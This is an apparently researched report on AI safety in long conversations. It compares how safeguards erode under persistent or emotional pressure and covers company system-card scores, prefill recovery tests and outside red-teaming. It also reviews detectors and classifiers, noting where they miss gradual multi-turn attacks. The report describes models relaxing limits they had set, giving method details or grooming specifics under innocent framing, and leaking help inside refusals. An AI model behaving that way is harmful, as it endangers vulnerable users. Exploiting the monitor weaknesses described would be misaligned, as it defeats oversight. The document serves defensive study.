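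A bigger problem is that the researchers generated the conversations of each length separately. Their figures imply that only about 4.6% of seven-exchange conversations failed at the first reply, less than half the rate in the one-exchange runs. The simulated user may have opened more gently when it had more messages to come, although its printed instructions don't give a planned length. Or the judge may have passed over mild early lapses when it had a longer conversation to read. In either case, the one-exchange rate is a poor estimate of h in the longer runs. If h is 4.6%, a constant risk would produce a 28% failure rate at seven exchanges, almost exactly what the test measured.

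Despite that match, the estimated risk varied from reply to reply. Based on the published timing of first failures, it was roughly 4.6% for the first reply, 6% for each of the next two, just under 5% for the fourth and fifth, and 3% for the last two. The late decline would be expected once the weakest models and the hardest scenarios had already failed. Pooling models and scenarios pushes the figure down over time, so it can't explain the early rise, which could come from eroding safeguards or from a user who presses harder after the first message.

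Whether safeguards seem to weaken during a conversation can depend on how a simulated user paces the pressure. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had simulated patients talk with three models for up to 20 exchanges, and stopped each conversation at the first breach. The most common breach was a promise that everything would certainly be fine. Some patients escalated on a fixed plan, while others adapted to each reply. The breach rates were nearly identical, at 87.3% and 88%, but the average first breach came at exchange 9.21 with the fixed plan and 4.64 with the adaptive patients. If the risk of a breach were the same at every exchange, these rates would put the average first breach at about exchange 7 in both cases. By that comparison, the same models seem to get weaker over the conversation with fixed-plan patients and stronger with adaptive ones.

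The overall rate also depends on which model simulates the user. When Liao and colleagues tried four models in that role on a smaller sample, the unsafe rate ranged from 5.13% with GPT-4o mini to 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They chose Gemini because it exposed the most failures. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means the 28.14% figure doesn't estimate how often real companion conversations go wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, makes a similar point about attack success rates, which depend on the judge, the assumed attacker and the number of attempts. It recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting results at that number.

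### Safety over fifty-one replies

The better evidence for erosion comes from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), in which Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis scored individual replies from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used two harmful prompts, one seeking specialised medical advice and the other dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing the original request, and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

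They measure length by depth, which counts messages from both speakers. The opening request is at depth 0, the model's replies are at odd depths, and the user's later messages are at even depths, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

For the shorter conversations, the researchers built trees in which the model wrote two replies to the opening request, the user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and so on, which gave 2,048 paths by depth 11. They built ten trees for each model and prompt and followed every branch. Branching to depth 101 would have been impossible, so for the longer conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and prompt. The table shows the share of safe replies.

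| Model | Subject | First reply | Depth 11 (sixth reply) | Depth 101 (fifty-first reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. The decline had begun by the second reply, around depth 3 or 4, and it slowed later. The starting rates are rough because each row has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees, but the fall is far too large for the small sample to explain.

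Having more chances to fail can't produce this pattern by itself. Each rate is measured at a single position, so it doesn't grow with the number of earlier replies. If every reply carried the same independent risk, the columns would be about equal.

However, the later rates include conversations that had already failed, and one unsafe reply may lead to another. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that, with the question held fixed, Llama 3.1 tended to refuse or answer sycophantically if it had done so in its previous reply. If each conversation had a constant chance of becoming unsafe at each turn and then stayed unsafe, the share of safe replies would fall steadily even though the risk of a first failure never changed.

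If GPT-OSS-20B had a 10% chance of tipping permanently into unsafe replies at each reply on the medical prompt, 53% of replies would be safe at depth 11, not far from the measured 46%. At depth 101, fewer than 1% would be safe, but the measured figure was 28%. Permanent tipping at that rate can therefore explain much of the early fall but not the later results, so some conversations must have recovered or held out. Recording when each conversation first failed would help to separate these possibilities. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations consider the time of first failure and recovery after partial compliance.

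The user's messages became milder while the replies became less safe. After depth 30 to 40, Llama Guard rated around half or more of the user's messages as safe for much of the remaining conversation. If a model responded only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer, so something earlier in the conversation seems to have affected them.

This doesn't settle the question, because the filter may have missed harmful aims expressed in mild wording, and the judge may have rated borderline replies more harshly when the surrounding conversation was hostile. The number of messages, the user's persistence and the model's concessions also grew together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the decline. The researchers attribute it to sustained persistence and don't claim that length alone had an effect.

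The study also tested only three fairly small models with two prompts, neither chosen for its emotional content. It shows that safety can keep falling well past the point where most tests stop, but not how quickly it would fall for a grieving user talking to a leading chatbot.

### Same length, different history

Experiments that score only the final reply give every conversation one chance to fail, so long conversations can't score worse just because they contain more replies. The results suggest that a conversation's content affects safeguards more than its length does.

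Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, gave eight models 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests, either directly or after an invented history in which the model had twice accepted or twice refused the same request. The models complied 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 81.0% after acceptances and 57.8% after refusals. Both histories contained the same number of replies, but one raised compliance and the other lowered it, so a longer conversation doesn't weaken refusals by itself. This is consistent with Jordan's finding that a harmless opening question lowered compliance in all nine models, by about 18 points on average.

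In a further test with 75 requests, Yang and colleagues preceded each final request with a dialogue that approached the task in stages. Average compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Just over half of the replies that switched from compliance to refusal mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that still complied. In some cases, a longer history seems to have made the model more likely to refuse.

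The increase that Guo and colleagues found in their stepwise conversations is too large to be explained by extra chances to fail alone. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 10% to 86%, while four chances at a constant 10% would give only 34%. But the steps were different and often milder requests than the single request, so the model may have complied more without its safeguards weakening. That would still be a serious failure, though repeating the safety instructions might not fix it.

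The most direct way to test the effect of length alone is to add text unrelated to the request. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added random padding to the context of AI agents. The effect on refusals varied by model and by type of harm. Refusals of some kinds of harmful task increased as the padding grew, while one model refused about 10% to 20% of tasks in most categories at every length. Random padding is a poor imitation of a conversation, but the results suggest that length alone has no single effect on refusals.

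Some safeguards also seem to hold up in moderately long conversations. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system that checks for signs of risk during a mental health conversation. The system's performance did not differ significantly between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. The comparison could have missed a small decline, and 18 turns is short compared with a conversation that lasts all night.

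Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, separated length from emotion by comparing neutral and distressed versions of the same conversation, though they studied encouragement of rash decisions rather than harmful requests. In one of their three scenarios, an office worker who earns about $75 a month from writing wants to quit and write full-time. Six models received the facts in one message, over several neutral messages, or over the same number of messages with expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six, scored how strongly the replies encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100.

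The average score was 12.2 with a single message, 18.6 with several neutral messages and 31.5 with several distressed ones. The 6.4-point increase from length was not statistically significant (p = 0.083) and came mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 12.9-point increase from emotion was significant. With only three scenarios, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of length, but it suggests that a long conversation in a neutral tone is a poor test of how a model will respond to someone in distress.

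The effect of emotion also varied considerably between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.0 in the neutral conversations and 47.6 in the distressed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10.1 in the neutral conversations and 6.9 in the distressed ones, which was not a significant change. Shin and colleagues report that its replies became more cautious when the user showed signs of vulnerability.

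## How do leading models score in long emotional conversations?

Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models in simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm and emotional dependence. They publish the scores in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Claude models almost always respond safely to single risky messages. But without a system prompt, recent Claude models behaved appropriately throughout only 54% to 74% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 82% to 100% with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai. The ChatGPT models that OpenAI released in August 2026 scored 90% to 98%, but those scores are calculated per message, so a model can score 90% and still fail in most conversations.

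### Anthropic's recent models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it said the model's results on child safety and mental health were comparable to those of Opus 5, released in July. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, but worse on covert influence campaigns and on tracking and surveillance. Tracking and surveillance would include a project like the one pursued by the man with the climbing questions.

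The table shows suicide and self-harm results from Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5 (June) and Fable 5.1 (September). The single-message column gives the share of risky messages, in seven languages, that the model answered without facilitating harm. The other two columns give the share of simulated conversations that the model handled appropriately from start to finish, with the margin of error in percentage points.

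| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (±14) | not on claude.ai |
| Opus 4.8 | 99.21% | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
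| Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65% | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |

The margins of error are too wide to support a ranking. If they are ordinary 95% margins, each Fable or Mythos model was tested on about 50 conversations and each Opus or Sonnet model on 90 to 100. That difference is consistent with Anthropic's practice of running Opus and Sonnet models both with and without extended thinking (step-by-step reasoning before a reply), and Fable and Mythos models only with it. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 scored 11 points below Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic doesn't consider the drop statistically significant. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and these tests leave those safeguards out, so the four-point difference between them is probably noise.

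Even the perfect score calls for some caution, because a model that passes all 50 conversations could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. Fable 5 scored 96% on the same measure in the June card, and Anthropic attributes such shifts between cards to routine updates of its tests. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how the model discussed suicide and self-harm, and reported that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed them.

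Anthropic updates these models quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the 5.1 models were released. But the gap between single messages and whole conversations appears in every model in the table, so it is a more dependable finding than any one model's score.

### From one message to a whole conversation

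Sonnet 5 handled 98.80% of single risky messages and 63% of whole conversations safely. The two tests differ in more than length, so the gap between the scores is not a reliable measure of how far its safeguards weaken over a conversation.

Some of the gap could arise simply because a conversation gives the model many chances to fail. If each reply had the 1.2% failure rate from the single-message test, and failures were independent, 63% of conversations would still have no failures after about 38 replies. On child safety, Sonnet 5 scored 99.95% on single messages and 88% (±3) on conversations. The same calculation gives roughly 250 replies, though an estimate from such a low failure rate is very rough. A simulated conversation is unlikely to run that long, so something besides the number of replies must be contributing.

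One possible explanation is the simulated user, which, unlike a single test message, can respond to what the model has just written. Its later messages may be harder to answer well.

The grading is also stricter for conversations. A reply to a single message passes if it doesn't facilitate harm, but a conversation passes only if the model behaved appropriately throughout, according to criteria specific to that kind of risk. Anthropic's reviewers criticised Sonnet 5 for sometimes giving details relevant to a suicide method, and also for suggesting a diagnosis, usually depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. They criticised Fable 5.1 for implying that self-harm works as a way of coping, and for validating users' fears about seeking help, in replies that otherwise discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. These failures differ in severity, so the 37% of conversations that Sonnet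 5 failed probably include minor lapses as well as dangerous ones.

Anthropic is more explicit about severity in child safety. Most of the weak replies that its experts found in Sonnet 5's conversations were less than ideal but not actively harmful, such as overly specific advice about selfies in scenarios where a young person was sexualising themselves. More seriously, the model occasionally gave information related to grooming when the request was framed to sound innocent. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 also sometimes accepted an academic or protective purpose and then gave specifics about grooming tactics. The company argues that this material wouldn't meaningfully help an abuser because child-protection literature is just as detailed. That argument is reasonable for information, but it doesn't cover help with applying a tactic to a particular child.

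Anthropic's experts read the conversations about eating disorders and describe what they find, but there is no score. Sonnet 5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.6 to promise that it would always be there or to ask the user to come back later, both of which could encourage emotional reliance. But it was slightly more likely to offer personal figures unprompted, such as an estimate of the user's calorie needs. Fable 5.1 also tended to calculate such figures for people who described restricting their food, usually while encouraging them to eat more. Even in that context, a number can become a target for someone with an eating disorder.

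### Acting on an earlier sign of distress

One part of Anthropic's test comes close to the central problem of gradual misuse. The simulated user discloses something distressing early on, such as having lost their job. Later, the user doesn't mention it again but asks for information that could bear on a method of suicide. Without the earlier disclosure, that question might deserve an ordinary answer.

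Sonnet 5 detected the risky context about as often as Sonnet 4.6, but it was less consistent in acting on it later and more often gave details relevant to a method. Its weakness was mainly in failing to account for the user's distress several messages later, so better detection of sad disclosures wouldn't fix it.

Anthropic doesn't explain why this happens. The latest message may have too much influence, as it did on models' positions along the assistant axis in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Practical questions helped in those experiments by drawing a model out of a harmful role and back to ordinary helpfulness. The same shift could be a problem when the practical question is the dangerous part. This is speculation, since Lu and colleagues studied older open models and didn't test whether models forget a user's earlier distress.

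Fable 5.1 had a related problem outside mental health. Reviewers noted that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In an election test, a user kept rewording a request for a list of invented supporters. The model kept refusing, but in its explanation it described how to make such a list, a failure that a grader looking only for refusals would have missed.

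Sonnet 5 also improved in some ways. In cybersecurity conversations, it tended to ask what a tool was for before starting work, while Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until something clearly harmful came up. In a surveillance test, Sonnet 5 drew up a scheme for profiling people but declined to apply it to real social media posts. Asking early is a sensible defence against gradual misuse because the model hasn't yet given any help. It is less clearly right in an emotional conversation, where a question about motives can sound like an accusation.

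### What the system prompt changes

With the claude.ai system prompt, the share of self-harm conversations handled appropriately rose 34 percentage points for Fable 5.1, 27 for Sonnet 5 and 21 for Opus 5. On child safety, Fable 5.1 rose from 84% to 100%, Opus 5 from 86% to 99% and Sonnet 5 from 88% to 96%. The models can evidently handle most of these conversations well, and need only a page of instructions to do so.

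Other companies' apps don't get these gains unless their developers write similar instructions, which Anthropic encourages for any product whose users could be in distress.

System prompts don't reliably improve safety in every area. With the claude.ai prompt, Sonnet 4.6's child safety score fell from 92% (±3) to 85% (±4). In Sonnet 5's tests, Anthropic observed that the prompt sometimes made the model more permissive towards fiction and creative writing. The prompt made little difference to any of the recent models in conversations about elections, and it had less effect on Sonnet 5's habit of introducing a diagnosis than on Fable 5's.

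### OpenAI's adversarial simulated users

OpenAI has published benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health since October 2025, when its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced them. They followed an update that OpenAI had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards.

In OpenAI's more recent dynamic tests, an adversarial simulated user reacts to whatever the model writes, and a grader checks every reply. In the standard version, the dialogue is fixed and the grader checks only the model's final reply. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives the share of the model's messages that did not violate OpenAI's safety policies.

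| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.901 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 0.816 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.984 |

Sol's only statistically significant change from the June model was on self-harm, where its score fell from 0.967 to 0.901. This means the share of violating messages tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Sol still did better than GPT-5.3 Instant.

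Scores on the standard test's self-harm conversations barely changed, from 0.937 for the June model to 0.934 for Sol. The standard and dynamic tests use different conversations, so the comparison isn't clean, but a decline could plausibly appear only in the dynamic test because each model's replies affect what comes next. A slightly worse reply can lead to a more difficult message, whereas a fixed dialogue gives every model the same history.

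OpenAI also tried the model with real users and saw no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It is investigating why the two results differ. The simulated users may be so unlike real ones that the decline doesn't matter in practice. OpenAI built the test around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. But a live experiment can also miss a real decline, because conversations like the simulated ones are presumably a small fraction of what ChatGPT handles. Failures in that fraction could triple without being noticeable among millions of harmless exchanges. The live result is therefore good evidence that Sol didn't get worse for the typical user, but weaker evidence about the few users the test is meant to represent.

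The August card also included OpenAI's first dedicated scores for users under 18, for whom ChatGPT must meet stricter standards. For instance, it should not engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. On difficult examples drawn from real use, Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm, 0.921 on emotional reliance and 0.808 on eating disorders. The June model had scored 0.635 on eating disorders, but OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between Sol and the GPT-5.5 models, which suggests that the test contains few cases.

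### Why the two companies' scores are not comparable

Sol scored 90% on self-harm and Sonnet 5 scored 63%, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT is much safer, because OpenAI counts safe messages and Anthropic counts conversations without a single failure.

If 99% of a model's replies are safe and failures are independent, the chance that a 40-reply conversation contains no failure is 0.99^40, or 67%. About a third of such conversations would therefore include at least one unsafe reply. The next table applies the same formula to Sol's results for three assumed conversation lengths.

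| Sol's score per message | Clean conversations, 10 replies | Clean conversations, 20 replies | Clean conversations, 40 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, 0.981 | 83% | 68% | 46% |
| Emotional reliance, 0.961 | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| Self-harm, 0.901 | 35% | 12% | 2% |

These are illustrations, not estimates of Sol's conversation scores. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would leave more conversations free of failure than the formula predicts.

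A per-message score barely constrains the conversation score unless we assume something about how failures cluster. If a share f of replies fail and every conversation has K replies, the share of conversations with no failures can be anywhere from 1−Kf (or zero, if that is negative) to 1−f. It is lowest when failures are spread as evenly as possible across conversations, and highest when they all fall in conversations where every reply fails. For Sol on self-harm, with ten replies per conversation, the range is 1% to 90%.

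Converting a per-conversation score into a per-message score is just as imprecise. Sonnet 5 failed 37% of its self-harm conversations. If those conversations had ten replies each, the share of safe messages could be anywhere from 63% to 96%. Sol's 90% falls within that range, so the published numbers don't show which model is safer, or whether the two are equally safe.

The two companies' tests differ in more than what they count. OpenAI checks whether a reply violates its policies, while Anthropic checks whether the model behaved appropriately under criteria written for each risk. OpenAI chose cases that its older models had handled badly, while Anthropic had experts write its scenarios. OpenAI ran its models at their lowest reasoning settings because most people use them that way, whereas Fable 5.1 always reasons before replying. Anthropic also cautions against comparing its own scores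 across subjects, so Sonnet 5's scores of 88% on child safety and 63% on self-harm don't establish that it protects children better than it helps people in crisis.

The share of safe messages is useful to a developer checking whether a new version has improved, because it uses every reply and so needs fewer conversations to detect a change. For a person in crisis, one bad reply may be enough to do harm, so the share of clean conversations better reflects the risk. However, that measure counts a conversation with one clumsy sentence the same as one that went wrong throughout. Publishing both figures, along with the number of replies, would remove much of the confusion.

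OpenAI has a separate test for users who are determined to get forbidden help and can keep trying, a case that neither earlier figure suits. Attackers probe, adapt and escalate over several turns, and OpenAI reports the model's worst-case rather than average success in resisting them. Sol and Luna performed about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI treats these results as only a rough indication, partly because scores vary more when the attacker gets more attempts.

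### Rescuing a conversation that has already gone wrong

In most of these tests, the model starts a new conversation and writes every reply in it. In real use, someone may spend weeks talking to an older version that agreed too readily, then continue the same chat after an update.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a test of this situation that used real conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared through the product's feedback button. The conversations were with older Claude models, and some of the replies were poor. Each tested model had to continue a conversation from the middle, with the older model's replies presented as its own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

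The test addresses the problem of precedent more directly than a conversation score does, because a model that has apparently been endorsing a user's despair for twenty messages must either contradict itself or carry on. The technique, called prefilling, also separates avoiding the first mistake from recovering from it. An ordinary multi-turn test mixes these two abilities together, though a model could be good at one and bad at the other. The scores are about a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced the models several times, so the scores are more useful as evidence that recovery can improve than as a guide to current Claude models.

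Newer models don't always improve on every measure. In a broader audit of Sonnet 5's behaviour, Anthropic found that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6, though it improved on most other measures. That audit covered many kinds of misbehaviour and wasn't specific to emotional conversations.

Recovery can also hurt the user in a way that a pass rate can't measure. Someone who has relied on a warm, agreeable companion may experience a sudden correction as rejection. The best reply probably acknowledges the change and stays kind while declining to continue in the same direction, which is harder to write and grade than a refusal.

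### Tests by outsiders

Companies that test their own models have a stake in the scores, and they choose the scenarios, the simulated user and the grading. Outside testers can check some of this, but their results depend just as much on test design.

Anthropic had several outside groups attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on a variety of real attack strategies. The attacker held conversations seeking answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information for two of the 200, both from the second group. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

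These results are far better than the self-harm scores, but the outside testers were using a model with its cybersecurity safeguards on, including classifiers that can block an exchange. Turning on the remaining safeguards in the mental health tests would probably help less, because the self-harm classifier only adds a helpline banner and leaves the reply to the model. Safety therefore depends more on the model's own judgement in an emotional conversation than in a request for attack code.

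Independent tests of emotional conversations can come out better or worse than a company's own. In CompanionEval, GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 5.39% of seven-exchange conversations. OpenAI's own test found violations in 3.5% of Luna's messages on emotional reliance. If those violations were independent, about 22% of seven-reply conversations would contain at least one. The two tests' subjects only partly overlap, and Luna's failures may have clustered in a few conversations. OpenAI also chose cases that earlier models had struggled with, so its test may be harder. Transluce's simulations of users in crisis, however, found most models too willing to help with farewell notes, a weakness that an average over many kinds of conversation could hide.

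## Can danger be detected when no single message is harmful?

Software can detect some gradual misuse, but only if it reads enough text to recognize the harm in the messages taken together. For example, a classifier would find nothing wrong with the friendly message in a climber's voice unless it also read what the man said earlier about his former girlfriend. If he had described the breakup in a different chat, even a classifier that read the entire current chat would miss the connection.

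| What the classifier reads | Signal gained | Cost in computing and privacy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | Open requests and plain disclosures | Lowest for both | Anything that depends on context |
| Message and reply | Harmful help given in answer to a mild request | Must keep pace with the reply; covers both sides of the chat | Innocent-looking replies that serve a harmful aim |
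| Whole conversation | Escalation and earlier disclosures | Grows with length; the software rereads intimate details at every turn | Anything the user said in another chat |
| Several conversations | Plans and crises that develop over days | Needs stored records about a person | Other accounts, other services and life offline |

Each level contains everything in the level above it, so it should detect at least as much. Tests don't always bear this out.

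### When more context makes detection worse

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applies GradSafe, a detector built for single prompts, to dialogue. GradSafe pairs the user's message with the start of a compliant answer and computes the gradient, which shows how the model's internal settings would have to change to make that answer more likely. It then measures how closely this gradient matches the typical gradient for harmful prompts. This requires access to the model's internals but not a finished reply, so the detector can act before the model answers.

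The researchers fed GradSafe the user's messages one at a time, in overlapping groups of two to seven, or all together. When they scored single messages or groups, they used the highest score as the score for the whole conversation. The attacks were 537 multi-turn conversations written by people. The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

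With groups of three messages, the detector scored 0.98 when the harmless conversations were 183 examples written by a language model, but 0.76 when they were 2,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat. The alarm threshold transferred even less well, flagging 9% of the model-written conversations and 91% of the real ones. The WildChat sample included some text that resembled attacks, which the researchers kept because real traffic contains it too.

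On the real conversations, reading one message at a time worked best, with a score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for reading the whole history at once. At a threshold that allowed 10% false positives, the single-message method caught 51% of attacks and the whole-history method caught 32%. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which ordinary messages weaken the signal from the few suspicious ones.

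However, the ranking didn't hold on a second model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. There, the whole history gave the best result, but its score of 0.59 was barely useful. The detector also failed on 149 successful attacks from an automated method that escalates gradually. It scored 0.50 on single messages and 0.31 on groups of three, where it usually rated ordinary conversations as more dangerous than the attacks. One reason the researchers suggest is that real chats can be emotionally intense, while these attacks used neutral, formal language. If that is right, the detector would be most likely to flag upset people with harmless requests.

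*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) used a different method and found that context clearly helped. When its detector read each user message alone, it wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6% of harmful ones. When it also read the user's earlier messages, those figures fell to 22% and 4%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 82 harmless conversations, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a drop from 42 false alarms to 18 is unlikely to be due to chance.

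Earlier messages can explain an odd request or make a suspicious one harder to detect. The effect seems to depend on how the detector combines the messages, so giving an existing classifier a longer transcript may not make it more accurate.

### What the reply adds

A detector that reads only the user's messages has another weakness, because the first harmful text in a gradual conversation may come from the model. Ash, a mental health chatbot described in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), has a separate classifier that monitors the user's text for suicide risk but has no access to the chatbot's replies. That can be enough to detect a user in crisis, but not a bad answer from the chatbot.

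Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check the model's replies as well as users' prompts. They are trained on artificial examples generated using a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It checked prompts and replies separately, and testers later got past it with replies whose meaning was clear only alongside the prompt.

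*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this design with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the earlier system, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

They then reduced the computation needed by checking all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reuses numbers the main model already computes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for another check. The combined system used about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight of their target questions.

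These results are impressive, but the constitution, training examples and attack tests dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results provide no direct evidence about suicide, stalking, fraud or emotional manipulation.

Screening everything quickly and rereading a small share with care should also work for emotional conversations, and it makes reading context much more practical. The accuracy is less likely to carry over. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever requests them, so a classifier can find the harm in the text itself. The message in a climber's voice would be harmless if the sender really were a climber looking for company, so a classifier has to infer the danger from the man's circumstances, and it may have only his own account of them.

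Success is also easier to define for weapons, because Anthropic's testers could count the specific details in a reply and compare it with an unprotected model's answer. No similar measure exists for how much a sympathetic reply helped someone deceive a former partner. The low flag rate for weapons is also a poor guide to emotional misuse, because ordinary users rarely discuss weapons chemistry but often discuss loneliness and jealousy.

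One part of Anthropic's training method addresses a problem common to all gradual misuse. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful. If training labels every point in a conversation by how it ends, the probe learns to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the points where the probe's estimate of harm is highest, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and raise its estimate when the conversation changes.

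### How CompanionGuard learns where a conversation turns

Liao and colleagues dealt with the same problem by changing the training examples. They built CompanionGuard, a classifier for companion chatbots, from conversations that had failed in their CompanionEval tests. Claude Sonnet 5 had identified the companion's unsafe replies in each one. The researchers cut each conversation off just before the user message that preceded the first unsafe reply, and labelled this version safe. They then added that message and the unsafe reply, and labelled the result unsafe.

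For example, if the companion's fifth reply was the first unsafe one, the safe version ended with the fourth reply and the unsafe version with the fifth. The researchers discarded everything after that. The two versions differ by a single exchange, so the classifier has to learn what changed rather than treat the whole conversation as suspect because it ended badly. A conversation whose first reply was unsafe produced only an unsafe example.

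The researchers used 16,846 of the resulting 17,703 examples to train a version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and kept the other 857 for testing. Training on complete failed conversations gave a false positive rate of 45.90% on the test examples, compared with 27.05% when the conversations were cut at the first unsafe reply.

CompanionGuard classifies the latest reply as safe or identifies which of 13 kinds of harm it contains. The main score is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all 14 categories, including "safe", so a rare kind of harm counts as much as a common one. Each category's F1 score combines precision, the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that it finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so F1 is high only if both are high.

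CompanionGuard's macro-F1 was 68.31 out of 100, 30.95 points above that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies text under whatever policy it receives, even though the researchers gave that model the same 13 categories. CompanionGuard's advantage is mainly in identifying the type of harm. On the simpler question of whether a reply was safe, its F1 was 77.46, slightly below GPT-5.6 Luna (78.61) and Claude Sonnet 5 (78.33), neither of which had special training for the task.

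Going by the published figures, CompanionGuard missed about 26% of the unsafe replies in the test and flagged 27% of the safe ones. All the safe examples came from conversations that were about to go wrong, so they may have been unusually hard to classify, and we can learn little from them about how often CompanionGuard would flag an ordinary conversation.

CompanionGuard lost most of its test score on real conversations. On CompanionHarm, a set of 1,391 real companion dialogues, its macro-F1 fell to 19.11. Its accuracy was 73.54%, only slightly above the roughly 70% it would have scored by calling every dialogue safe. Judging from these figures, it found only about a third of the harmful dialogues and wrongly flagged around 8% of the safe ones. It did better on 2,123 Replika conversations collected from Reddit, with a macro-F1 of 41.52. On both sets, it beat the version of Llama Guard 3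 that had the same categories but none of the new training, so the method does help.

CompanionGuard also addresses a different problem from the one gradual misuse usually raises, because it evaluates the companion's replies and not the user's intent. Its categories include manipulation, control and infidelity by the companion, and it could catch a reply that openly helps with a crime. But a warm message written for a romance scammer contains no mistreatment of the user, so CompanionGuard would probably not flag it.

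### Adding up evidence over a conversation

Some defences keep a running estimate of risk, which can rise even if no single message is harmful. There is evidence that repeated signs are more informative than isolated ones. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for psychological risk factors in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. When one factor appeared in a reply, others appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as their overall rates would predict, and factors also tended to recur in the next reply. According to the paper, a single detection is not sufficient evidence of psychological harm, but repeated detections are useful for monitoring.

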